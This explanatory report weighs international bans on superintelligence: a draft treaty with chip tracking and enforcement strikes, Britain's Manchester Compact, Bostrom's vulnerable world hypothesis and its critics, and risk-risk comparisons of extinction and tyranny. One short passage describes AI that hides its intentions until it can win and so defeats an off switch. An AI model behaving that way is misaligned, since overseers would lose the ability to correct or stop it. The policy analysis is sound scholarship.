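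Inspectors would enforce the limits by tracking chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a facility known to the technical body. Owners could keep their chips, but inspectors would use cameras and power meters to check what the chips were doing. If the technical body could not verify how the chips were being used, the owners would have to switch them off.

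The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. Under realistic but favourable conditions, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would need about a week to reach the lower training limit of 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the upper limit of 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster of that size could therefore exceed the lower limit but would find it impractical to reach the upper one.

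New chips are easier to track than old ones because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Inspectors would monitor the factories, and member countries would normally refuse to sell AI chips to anyone outside the treaty. The Council could also cap production so that no country could stockpile chips and then suddenly withdraw from the treaty.

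The limits on computing would achieve little if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable AI with less of it. The treaty would therefore restrict research into more efficient training of general-purpose AI, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. The technical body would ban some of this work and monitor the rest. No one could fund, teach or publish the banned work. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue if it did not make AI more capable in general.

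To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. Watching 5,000 people is feasible, but it would be much harder to watch the millions who know the basics of AI, any of whom might try an unconventional approach on ordinary computers.

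### Catching and stopping violators

Intelligence agencies can easily find a data centre with 100,000 advanced chips, and probably one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000, and expect that clusters of fewer than 100 could be quite hard to find. The legal limit of 16 chips is far below what anyone can reliably spot from outside, so enforcement would depend on sales records, police work and informants. The treaty would protect whistleblowers from retaliation and offer asylum to them and their families.

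A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the Council agreed, the host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. The need for consensus is again the weakness, because the United States or China could refuse an inspection on its own soil. The draft partly makes up for this by giving both countries all the technical body's information and letting them use their own spies and satellites.

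Violators would normally face sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council first. If these failed, or there was no time for them, any member country with credible evidence could take what the draft calls Protective Actions, such as sabotaging computers, seizing chips or bombing a data centre. It could do so even if the target had not signed the treaty, and without the Council's approval beforehand. It would have to explain its actions publicly and stop once the threat was over, and it could not take territory or overthrow the government. The Council would review the attack afterwards.

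Treaty members would promise not to retaliate against legitimate attacks, but this would not bind countries outside the treaty. Scher and colleagues cite the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 as precedents. They acknowledge that precedents show such measures are feasible but don't show that they will work.

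### When would the prohibition end?

The *Statement on Superintelligence* would lift the prohibition only when there is both "broad scientific consensus" on safety and control and "strong public buy-in", so the public could keep it in place after scientists were satisfied. The statement doesn't specify who would judge whether these conditions are met or how many scientists make a consensus. Its signatories range from Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, and they might well disagree about when to lift the prohibition.

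Scher and colleagues suggest somewhat different conditions, including a record of solving alignment problems over several years, agreement that the methods will work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single, globally monitored project to build it. Governments might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power first, but public support is not among the conditions listed.

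Both sets of conditions face Dean Ball's objection that finding out whether superintelligence is safe may require building much of it. Researchers could learn a lot from existing models and the smaller ones the treaty allows, but sceptics could always say that a superintelligence would behave differently. A prohibition intended to be temporary could therefore last indefinitely.

### Why a long ban gets harder to enforce

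Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computing. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that the number of operations required falls by two-thirds each year. On that trend, a training run at the treaty's upper limit in late 2026 could produce a model as capable as one that needed three times as many operations when they wrote the draft, roughly the number used to train DeepSeek-V3.

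A run that needs 10^24 operations today would become very hard to detect if it needed only 10^22, because 16 unmonitored H100s could finish it in a week. How soon that happens depends on how well the research restrictions work:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Years until a 10^24 run needs only 10^22 operations |
|---|---|
| 3 times (the past trend) | 4 |
| 1.5 times | 11 |
| 1.2 times | 25 |
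| 1.1 times | 48 |

A ban meant to last for decades would therefore have to slow progress from a factor of three a year to a factor of about 1.2 or less. Sudden breakthroughs are a further danger. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, delivered about two years' worth of progress on its own.

Cheaper and faster chips would shorten these times, because more people could afford the remaining operations. The treaty would slow chip progress by restricting research, but people outside the treaty might continue that research. The technical body could respond by lowering its limits, but then it would have to monitor many more computers. Eventually ordinary home computers could become dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try, although Nick Bostrom has considered surveillance on that scale.

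AI that can do AI research would undermine the treaty in another way. The treaty's rules mainly restrict training, and Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that running existing models would not obviously bring superintelligence much closer. But the AI Security Institute wrote in its recent letter that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". If existing models can find better algorithms, inspectors would have to check what people ask those models to do, which is far more intrusive than checking whether chips are training a new model. Scher and colleagues gave this as a reason not to delay.

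### The Manchester Compact

No government has proposed anything like the draft treaty. The most prominent official plan is Britain's "Manchester Compact". Burnham announced it on 30 November 2026 and hopes the G20 countries will agree to it at their summit in Manchester a year later. It starts from the principle that humans must always keep control of AI.

10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four goals for the compact. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should benefit the public. The AI Security Institute will first publish technical standards for countries to discuss. So far the plan includes no ban, no limits on computing and no penalties.

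Taken literally, the principle would forbid building any superintelligence that humans might fail to control, but the compact has no means of stopping a country that disagreed. American support also looks unlikely while Trump is president. He wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026). The compact could still help by getting countries used to sharing information about AI. Scher and colleagues also recommend starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, because no government is yet willing to sign the full treaty.

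### How much risk could each design remove?

Licensing could reduce the risk from careless companies in one country, but only as far as its tests are reliable. An off switch adds protection against AI that misbehaves visibly and early, but it would do little against the kind MIRI fears most, which hides its intentions until it can win.

A national ban would mainly delay superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but did not enforce the ban elsewhere, the next competitor would probably need a couple of years to catch up. A British ban would cause an even shorter delay, because most leading developers are in those two countries. A delay reduces the risk only if people use it to make AI safer or to persuade other countries to stop.

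A treaty could remove much more of the risk, but how much depends on whether it lasts and what people learn in the meantime. Suppose, for illustration, that superintelligence would carry a 10% risk of extinction if companies built it now, and a 2% risk if they waited until researchers understood it much better. Suppose also that the risk returns to 10% if the treaty fails before then. If the treaty has a 70% chance of lasting long enough, the overall risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. If it has only a 30% chance, the overall risk is 7.6%. The risk could be higher still if a secret project broke the treaty, because the people running it could not easily ask outsiders to check their work.

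A treaty would also postpone the kind of authoritarian capture that requires superintelligence. Scher and colleagues argue that without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people would control the first superintelligence, if anyone did. But every treaty design discussed here leaves most existing AI in use, so a government could still use it to spy on its citizens, and a terrorist could still use it to help make a biological weapon.

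## What harm could such a regime cause?

To enforce a ban on superintelligence, governments would need power over everyone who might break it. Critics fear that such a regime could become tyrannical or leave one approved group in charge of the world's most powerful technology. They also fear that it could start a war, or fail after making the race more dangerous. Another fear is that it could last forever and deprive humanity of whatever good superintelligence would have done.

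### Could preventing disaster require a police state?

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are useful inventions, grey balls do some harm, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity can't put a ball back once it has drawn it. It has not drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

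Bostrom's main example is a nuclear bomb that is easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Bombs turned out to need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, but Bostrom imagines that glass, metal and a battery had been enough. The government could close physics departments, but some of the banned students would work out why. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but people would hide some. After bombs had destroyed a few cities, the police would raid homes, pay informers and perhaps execute people on the spot for owning the wrong materials. This is Bostrom's optimistic version of the scenario, and in his pessimistic one society breaks up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

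The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Police can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone abhors.
- Nobody can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake.
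- People and governments have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global economic output for over a decade. Bostrom does not claim that the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

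A general defence against black balls would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To show what such policing might involve, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a "freedom tag", a device with cameras and microphones that hangs around the neck. AI analyses the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious, who can then send police or a drone. If this cost $140 per person per year, watching everyone on Earth would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. Bostrom expects that if easily made bombs destroyed several great cities, the public would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

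Bostrom also warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. A world government would be a single point of failure, because if a harmful ideology captured it, the regime might never allow anyone to try a better system. He gives no overall verdict. He says only that the hypothesis is a reason to want stronger policing and global governance, and that the more likely the hypothesis is, the stronger the reason. Narrower measures would help with some dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine.

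Preventing superintelligence would not require a panopticon at present. As long as building it takes huge numbers of specialised chips, it resembles the real atomic bomb, and inspectors can monitor the chips instead of the people. If better algorithms let people build it on home computers, it would resemble the easy bomb, and monitoring specialised chips would no longer be enough. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty tries to prevent such algorithms from being developed by restricting research, but enforcing that restriction means watching researchers.

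### Bostrom's critics

In his blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson says he has seen no data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage with guns, germs, hacking or anything similar. He also worries that focusing on extreme and very unlikely cases leads to bad policy. The lack of data on a trend is only limited reassurance, because a single black ball would be enough to cause a catastrophe and might appear without any earlier trend.

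Other critics argue that faster invention could be safer because technology also supplies antidotes. Cheap vaccines, for example, might defeat engineered viruses without any surveillance. Suppose an urn holds ten balls, including one black ball and its only antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw two at a time, the two come out together one time in nine, and the chance that the black ball comes out first falls to 44%.

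This assumes that an antidote works as soon as somebody discovers it. But a vaccine has to reach billions of people to counter an engineered virus that needs to be released only once. The argument is even weaker for superintelligence, because a method of control would be little use if researchers discovered it the day after they lost control.

The critics are more persuasive about the surveillance state itself. It would have to stay in power to do its job, so it would hunt down dissenters and suppress inventions that threatened its position. It would also want dangerous technologies for its own use. Bostrom's panopticon depends on AI, and he suggests that a world authority might keep nuclear weapons. An agency that searched for forbidden AI would be tempted to use more capable AI itself, because that would help it search. The state might also fail to use its power to solve the problem, as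 many governments subsidise fossil fuels that they could tax heavily.

Defenders of stronger controls reply that governments could watch a few dangerous activities closely for a limited time, without creating a permanent police state. The critics doubt that governments would give up such powers afterwards.

### Thiel's warning

Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the surveillance and data company Palantir, thinks people should worry much more about world government than about the disasters it is supposed to prevent. He discusses Bostrom's paper in *Part II Apocalypse Now*, a Hoover Institution interview recorded in October 2024. Thiel says a government would have to "monitor every keystroke everywhere" to stop anyone from programming dangerous AI. He compares such a government, which no outside power could check, to an East Germany that nobody could escape.

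Thiel links this government to the Antichrist, who in Christian tradition deceives and rules the world before it ends. Old novels about the Antichrist never properly explained how he took power. Thiel thinks nuclear weapons supplied the explanation, because a would-be ruler can now frighten people with the end of the world and then offer them peace and safety. He argues that people ignore the danger of a world state because it is presented as the solution to all the other dangers.

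By July 2026 Thiel was applying this warning to AI treaties. According to *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Thiel thinks AI safety researchers such as Yudkowsky unwittingly serve the Antichrist by helping to build institutions that a future tyrant would need. Lichtenberg objects that nobody can debate an AI rule in good faith with people who think it serves the Antichrist. He adds that the theory suits Thiel financially, because it condemns everyone who might regulate his investments.

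Thiel's financial interests don't make him wrong. Apart from the theology, he claims that fear makes people accept powers they would otherwise refuse, and that a world government would have no rivals to restrain it. Both claims are plausible, and Bryan Caplan's work on totalitarianism supports the second. But a treaty that limits AI chips is much narrower than a world government, and Thiel doesn't show that one would lead to the other.

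### Does banning one technology lead to tyranny?

Yudkowsky and Soares think a ban on developing superintelligence would not give governments too much power. In *Isn’t this handing too much power to governments?*, part of their book's online supplement, they point out that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons. They say that one more ban would matter a lot to the AI industry but little to society as a whole, and would no more produce totalitarianism than nuclear arms treaties did. Advanced AI currently needs so many chips and so much electricity that a ban could be enforced without intruding on ordinary people. They accept that a laptop might be enough to build it in ten years if chips and algorithms keep improving, which is one reason they want development to stop now.

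They offer no evidence for the nuclear comparison, but history largely supports it. The International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards in more than 180 countries. Japan, Germany and Canada have accepted its inspections for decades and are still free. Most of their citizens have never met an inspector, because the inspectors track uranium and plutonium, which few people own. A treaty that tracked only large clusters of AI chips could be just as unobtrusive.

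Nuclear controls have also restricted speech, which is a closer parallel to a ban on AI research. In 1979 the American government obtained a court order to stop a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, although the writer had relied on unclassified sources. The government dropped the case six months later, after a newspaper printed similar information. The United States remained a democracy, but few people want to publish research on hydrogen bombs. Far more people work on AI, so similar restrictions on AI research would have a wider effect.

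Emergency powers have a worse record. In February 1933, the day after a fire gutted the German parliament, Hitler's government issued an emergency decree suspending freedom of speech, freedom of assembly and the privacy of letters. The decree stayed in force until the Nazi regime fell in 1945. Hitler already wanted a dictatorship, and the decree gave him a legal way to start building one.

Democracies can misuse emergency powers too. France declared a state of emergency after the terrorist attacks in Paris in November 2015. Within weeks, the police used it to put climate activists under house arrest before a UN summit. Parliament extended the emergency six times. It ended after two years, but by then a new law had made some of the powers permanent.

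Governments have also used surveillance powers beyond the most serious cases. In 2008 a British council used a covert surveillance law to follow a family for about three weeks and check whether they lived in a school's catchment area. In the United States, a law passed after the attacks of September 2001 let investigators demand records relevant to a terrorism investigation. The government secretly interpreted "relevant" broadly enough to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

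A preventive regime could need both kinds of power. Counting chips resembles nuclear inspection, while questioning researchers, restricting publications and searching for hidden computers are closer to emergency and surveillance powers. Yudkowsky and Soares's comparison is therefore probably right for a ban that starts soon and focuses on large data centres, but it is much less reassuring for a ban that lasts decades and has to cover research and ordinary computers.

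### Would one approved group control AI?

Dean Ball argues that a ban would create a monopoly, because only one officially approved group could study whether superintelligence is safe. In his debate with Max Tegmark, published by The Cognitive Revolution, he predicts that in practice the ban would apply to models a couple of generations ahead. For example, GPT-6 might be legal and GPT-7 forbidden.

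Ball thinks licensing would also concentrate power, because industries and workers threatened by AI would use the regulator to block AI. He imagines a law that makes the nine Supreme Court justices vote publicly on whether each new model is likely to take over the world. He would not support the law, but it would not worry him much, and he expects that a beneficial GPT-7 would pass unanimously. He would worry about a panel of union representatives and other interested parties who voted on whether the model might eliminate jobs or be dangerous in some vaguer way. That panel might reject a model that would do a great deal of good.

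Ball fears a future in which a small group rules over a large underclass, with a middle class between them living off legal privileges. He calls this a "rentier state" because the rulers' power comes from controlling something everyone needs. He thinks many kinds of regulation, including licensing, would make this future substantially more likely.

Ball also warns that regulation can preserve outdated assumptions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines, relies on trials that measure average results in large groups. He says such trials are poorly suited to personalised cancer treatments, because each patient's cancer is different. Reform is hard because the people who run the trials benefit from the present system.

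Ball would rather regulate physical bottlenecks, for instance by making companies that synthesise DNA check their orders for dangerous sequences. He thinks courts could deal with many other harms, and formal standards could develop from experience. He concedes that lawsuits can't deal with the worst disasters, because a company that caused $100 trillion of damage could never pay for it. He opposed a California AI safety bill in 2024 but supported a narrower one a year later, partly because he had concluded from OpenAI's o1 model that AI could soon make biological and cyber attacks easier.

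Tegmark answers the monopoly argument only indirectly. Under his proposal, any company could sell powerful AI if it met the safety standards. He compares this to nuclear power, where companies choose their own designs but must show that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The standards would be light for translation software and strict for AI that designs DNA. Tegmark would be happy to start with a single rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that their AI won't overthrow the government. He agrees that decisions about further standards could become very political.

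He also says that some signatories of the *Statement on Superintelligence* are themselves worried about concentrated power. They fear that superintelligence would leave everyone else economically useless and dependent on a few people in San Francisco.

Tegmark's proposal only partly answers Ball's objection. It doesn't create a legal monopoly, but Tegmark thinks nobody could yet show that a superintelligence was safe, so his standards would at first work as a ban. Somebody would still have to do the research needed to end that ban. The single, globally monitored project that Scher and colleagues eventually want is close to the cartel Ball describes.

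Such a project might still be better than the present race, because one person would find it harder to capture a project that the United States and China monitored jointly. But other countries might fear that the two governments would keep the technology for themselves.

A poorly designed ban could concentrate power even more than the present race does. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, warns that a national security exemption would push AI work from civilian companies into the military. This could lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight and a greater risk of AI-assisted coups. The ban Yudkowsky and Soares propose avoids this problem in principle, because it would also forbid governments from building superintelligence.

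### How could a ban fail?

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause in AI development, or a campaign for one, could backfire. The table groups them by what happens to the pause.

| What happens | Possible harm |
|---|---|
| Campaigners fail to get a pause | No disaster follows, so people stop believing warnings. Some campaigners become violent. AI companies close ranks and marginalise safety researchers. Governments notice how important AI is and race harder. |
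| The pause comes too early or has bad rules | People conclude that it was pointless and refuse a later pause that would help. Paperwork replaces real safety work. |
| The pause leaves gaps | Work moves underground, to less cooperative countries or into the military. |
| Countries don't trust one another | Some cheat in secret. Accusations of cheating lead to conflict. |
| The pause holds for years | The economy suffers and people fight over limited resources. Advanced AI isn't available to reduce other dangers. Unused advances in chips and algorithms build up. Enforcement becomes totalitarian. The pause becomes permanent. |

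Bostrom presents these dangers as plausible but doesn't estimate how likely they are. They can't all happen together, because a pause that nobody obeys won't become permanent. But reducing one danger can increase another. Strict worldwide enforcement makes cheating harder, but it also makes tyranny and a permanent pause more likely. If enforcement is loose, secret projects and the least cooperative states will be the ones still developing superintelligence.

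The build-up of unused advances could make the end of a pause especially dangerous. Suppose training stops for five years but research continues, and each year algorithms become three times as efficient and chips give 1.4 times as much computing for the same money. By the end, a given budget would buy about 1,300 times as much effective computing (3^5 × 1.4^5). Companies could then make five years' worth of progress in a few months, leaving society no time to adapt to the models in between. Restricting research as well would reduce this danger.

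Cheating is a real danger, as the history of arms control shows. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspectors, and secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. Nuclear inspectors in Iraq checked only the sites it declared, and did not discover its secret enrichment programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

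Force may not solve the problem either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and Iraq then moved towards the secret programme that inspectors missed. Scher and colleagues' treaty would allow attacks on suspected data centres. Such an attack could start a conflict over faulty intelligence, and even if the intelligence was right, the owners might rebuild somewhere harder to find.

Despite these examples, arms control has had some success. Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and international inspectors have confirmed the destruction of all declared chemical weapons stockpiles. A preventive regime could tolerate some cheating if the cheaters stayed far from building superintelligence. But it could tolerate less than nuclear arms control does, because a single successful project might cause a catastrophe.

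The dangers of a failed ban also have to be compared with those of an uncontrolled race, which could itself cause a war. Bostrom notes that even an unsuccessful campaign for a ban could attract more money for safety research or make governments prepare more seriously for advanced AI.

### Could a temporary ban become permanent?

Bostrom gives two reasons why a pause might never end. One is that people often put off something they want because starting is unpleasant, just as a person may sincerely plan to swim but hesitate every time they reach the cold water. Governments might likewise plan to build superintelligence eventually but postpone it whenever the date arrives.

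Decision-makers could also rationally keep waiting. If they are always fairly young and healthy, they can wait decades for an AI that might cure their diseases. By then, a new group with the same reason to wait may be in charge. Competition would normally end such delays because somebody would go ahead. Bostrom worries more about a single dominant power or an international body that could freely choose when to go ahead.

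Bostrom thinks a ban is more likely to become permanent if it grows out of a mass movement that stigmatises the whole idea of superintelligence than if officials adopt it for practical reasons. This is a problem for campaigners, who may need a mass movement to get a ban at all.

Some research pauses have ended within a few years, but other restrictions have lasted for decades. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and the following year scientists agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. In 2014 the American government stopped funding some research that could make viruses more dangerous, and it lifted the pause three years later. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973, and no president ordered an end to it until 2025.

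The two research pauses are encouraging, but in those cases scientists could study the dangers with small experiments in secure laboratories. There may be no equally safe way to test a superintelligence.

How much humanity would lose depends on what the ban covers. Tegmark expects specialised AI to provide new medicines, driverless cars and large gains in productivity while superintelligence is delayed, perhaps for 20 years. Under his approach, humanity would lose only the additional benefits of superintelligence. Scher and colleagues' limits on training would also block many less powerful general-purpose models, so humanity would lose more.

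A government can repeal a ban but can't reverse extinction, which is a good reason to accept some risk of waiting too long. But repeal would not help people who had died in the meantime of diseases that superintelligence could have cured. Repeal might also be impossible if the regime had become a tyranny.

### Which safeguards would help?

A law can limit officials to a specific danger and to things they can measure, such as large clusters of chips. Bostrom's argument supports only the power to suppress actions that nearly everyone condemns and to solve international problems that could devastate civilisation, not a general increase in state power. Nuclear inspectors have mostly kept to nuclear material and related facilities for more than half a century. But American officials used the flexible word "relevant" in a law to justify collecting phone records in bulk. A ban that lets officials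 regulate anything they consider a "precursor" to superintelligence would be open to the same abuse.

**Expiry dates** force legislators to vote again if they want to keep a power. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 expired on schedule after two years. But renewal can become a habit. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in 1979, and American presidents have renewed it every year for more than four decades.

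Expiry dates are also riskier for a ban on superintelligence than for an ordinary emergency law, because companies could use the ban to prepare to race once it ended. Legislators could reduce this risk by letting the most intrusive powers, such as searching homes or restricting publications, expire before the rules on monitoring chips.

**Divided authority.** If inspectors, judges and the people who order penalties answer to different institutions, no single leader can easily use the regime against opponents. Independent inspectors can contradict a powerful government. In March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the UN Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium were not authentic, and that his inspectors had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. He was right, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq two weeks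 later. The American and Chinese vetoes in Scher and colleagues' treaty would stop either country from controlling the regime alone, but they would also weaken inspections.

Courts can stop abuses and compensate victims. A British tribunal ruled in 2010 that the council's surveillance of the family was unlawful, and Parliament later required councils to get a magistrate's approval before using such powers. Secret courts are less reliable. From 2006, an American court that heard only the government's side repeatedly approved the collection of phone records, but an ordinary appeals court ruled in 2015 that the law did not authorise it.

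**Public inspection.** The appeals court could rule on the phone records programme only because Edward Snowden had revealed it in 2013. An official oversight board then reported finding no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to the outcome of a counterterrorism investigation. In 2015, when the law behind the programme was about to expire, Congress ended the bulk collection. Publicity, an independent review, a court and an expiry date all helped end the collection, but it had already gone on for years. A preventive regime could publish its rules, how many inspections it carries out and why it imposes penalties, while keeping dangerous technical details secret.

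These cases are good evidence that safeguards can correct abuses in democracies, though often after years of harm. They are much weaker evidence about a worldwide regime, which might include dictatorships and have no court above it. Nobody has tested safeguards on an institution that could inspect AI projects everywhere and call on members to attack violators. The safeguards would also be under the most pressure when people were most frightened.

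Bostrom suggests a short pause if American and Chinese projects were close to building dangerous AI. Both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest AI data centres were idle. This would require far less surveillance than a ban on research and would be less likely to become permanent. He thinks a pause at that stage would also do more for safety than an earlier one, because researchers could study the systems that mattered most. But it would come when both countries were closest to a decisive advantage and had the strongest reason to cheat. A pause of a few months would also be too short if alignment needed decades of work.

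## How should probability and severity be combined?

The usual method is to work out the expected loss twice, once for a world in which companies may build superintelligence and once for a world with a preventive regime. For the three outcomes, it is:

L = p_E × s_E + p_V × s_V + p_T × s_T

Here p is a probability, s is a severity, and the letters stand for extinction (E), vast suffering (V) and lasting tyranny (T). The severities are the same in both worlds, so the difference between the totals depends only on how far the regime moves each probability:

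L(without regime) − L(with regime) = Δp_E × s_E + Δp_V × s_V + Δp_T × s_T

Each Δp is the probability without the regime minus the probability with it. The regime is worth having if the sum is positive. Lost benefits would count as one more loss, as they do in some numerical models of the choice.

A risk is therefore an argument for or against a regime only if the regime would change it. If the risk of extinction would be 10% and the risk of tyranny 3% with or without the regime, neither is a reason to adopt or reject it.

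### Weighing one risk against another

Policy analysts call this kind of comparison risk-risk analysis. John Graham and Jonathan Wiener developed it in the 1990s. It weighs the target risk, which officials want to reduce, against the countervailing risks of reducing it.

*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener, 1998) compares regulators to doctors, whose treatments also do harm. It cites a study of more than 30,000 New York hospital records, in which medical care injured patients in 3.7% of hospital stays and killed them in about 0.5%. These figures don't justify closing hospitals, because they leave out what would have happened to the patients without treatment.

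Wiener also warns against exaggerating countervailing risks. Workers who clean up toxic waste sites sometimes die in accidents, but they would have faced some risk in other jobs too, so only the extra risk counts against the clean-up. Critics of a preventive regime should likewise count only the repression it adds, since governments will have powerful surveillance tools whether or not they ban superintelligence.

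Sometimes a better design reduces both risks. By 1997, passenger airbags in American cars had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. A weaker airbag would have killed fewer children but also saved fewer adults, while a "smart" airbag could protect both. Wiener calls such options "risk-superior". A regime that monitored large clusters of chips and left researchers alone might be one, if it prevented superintelligence as well as a more intrusive one would.

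Regulators tend to neglect side effects outside their remit. An agency set up to prevent superintelligence would presumably get much more blame if somebody built it than if the agency's inspectors slowly eroded civil liberties.

### An illustrative comparison

The numbers in this example are invented. Extinction has a severity of 1, and *t* is the severity of lasting tyranny on the same scale.

| Outcome | Without the regime | With the regime | Change in percentage points | Severity |
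|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 10% | 6% | −4 | 1 |
| Lasting tyranny | 1% | 3% | +2 | *t* |

The regime prevents 4 × 1 in expected harm and adds 2 × *t*, so it breaks even when *t* is 2. Someone who thinks tyranny is half as bad as extinction should support the regime, and someone who thinks it is three times as bad should oppose it, even if they agree on every probability in the table.

Suppose the regime also adds 0.02 percentage points to the probability of an outcome 100 times as bad as extinction, such as a state that torments vast numbers of digital minds. This adds 0.02 × 100, or 2, to the regime's expected harm. The regime now breaks even when 4 = 2*t* + 2, so *t* is 1. This one-in-5,000 chance halves the break-even point, and the regime is worth having only if tyranny is less bad than extinction.

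The result is just as sensitive to how well the regime works. If the regime cut the risk of extinction only from 10% to 9%, the break-even point would be 0.5 without the extreme outcome. Including the extreme outcome, the regime would do more harm than good even if tyranny were harmless. If better safeguards held the added risk of tyranny to 1 percentage point instead of 2, the original break-even point would rise from 2 to 4.

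### Three mistakes

Superintelligence and a ban on it could both lead to authoritarian capture, but people often count only one of these risks. Suppose superintelligence carries a 5% risk of capture. A ban that delays it cuts this to 2%, but the powers used to enforce the ban add a 3% risk. The total is still 5%, although someone would see a rise of 3 points if they counted only the risk from the ban's powers, or a fall of 3 points if they counted only the risk from superintelligence.

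Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, comes close to this mistake. In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, he argues that doubling life expectancy quickly is a poor bet if it risks everyone dying or losing their freedom, and that it may be worth waiting a bit longer for a cure for cancer. This is a good case for a voluntary slowdown, but a ban enforced by inspectors and police also puts some freedom at risk, so it needs a further argument.

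Another mistake is to compare a yearly risk directly with a one-off risk, such as a 10% chance of extinction. A 0.1% chance each year that a regime turns into a lasting tyranny adds up to about 4.9% over 50 years (1 − 0.999^50). At that rate, the regime in the example would add its 2 points of tyranny risk in about 20 years. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, the added harm would exceed the 4-point benefit after about 41 years. A regime meant to last for decades therefore has to be much safer per year than one meant to last five years.

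The third mistake is to forget that extinction is permanent, whereas governments can lift a ban. Suppose the 10% risk of extinction is the average of two equally likely cases, one in which alignment is easy and superintelligence carries a 1% risk, and one in which alignment is hard and the risk is 19%. Building now means accepting the 10% risk. If a delay reveals which case is true, people can build superintelligence if alignment is easy and hold off if it is hard, which lowers the overall risk to 0.5 × 1%, or 0.5%. Building it first would also reveal which case is true, but possibly too late to prevent extinction.

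The severity of extinction already includes its permanence, so adding a separate penalty for permanence would count it twice. Waiting has additional value only if people learn something in the meantime and can act on it. Dean Ball objects that they may not learn enough without building a large part of a superintelligence.

People must also still be able to lift the ban. Sienicki and Sienicki treat disempowerment as permanent once people have no realistic means of restoring their influence. By that test, a ban is reversible as long as voters can repeal it, but not once it has produced a locked-in tyranny. The reversibility argument therefore supports a ban only to the extent that its safeguards keep repeal possible.

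Waiting is also worth much less if only one side waits. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries that each compare the possible harm from losing control with the expected benefit of racing. For some levels of harm, both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, but each fears the other will race while it pauses. A country in that position can't assume pausing alone will lower the risk much.

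### Precaution on both sides

Some people would rather not calculate at all when the probabilities are this uncertain. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* that the precautionary principle should apply when a danger is extremely severe and its likelihood is unknown. They take the principle to mean evaluating such risks carefully before taking them and not experimenting in potentially catastrophic ways.

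The principle has more than twenty definitions. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, picks out three of increasing strictness:

- Weak: where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures. The 1992 Rio Declaration takes this form.
- Strong: people who want to carry out a potentially harmful activity have to show that it is safe.
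- Super-strong: nobody may carry out the activity until science shows that the damage will not occur.

The super-strong version of the precautionary principle forbids both superintelligence and a worldwide enforcement regime to prevent it, because nobody can prove that the first will be harmless or that the second will never become tyrannical. The Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle* objects more generally that the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. The weak version avoids this objection only because it requires measures to be cost-effective, and deciding which measures are cost-effective means comparing the two sets of risks again.

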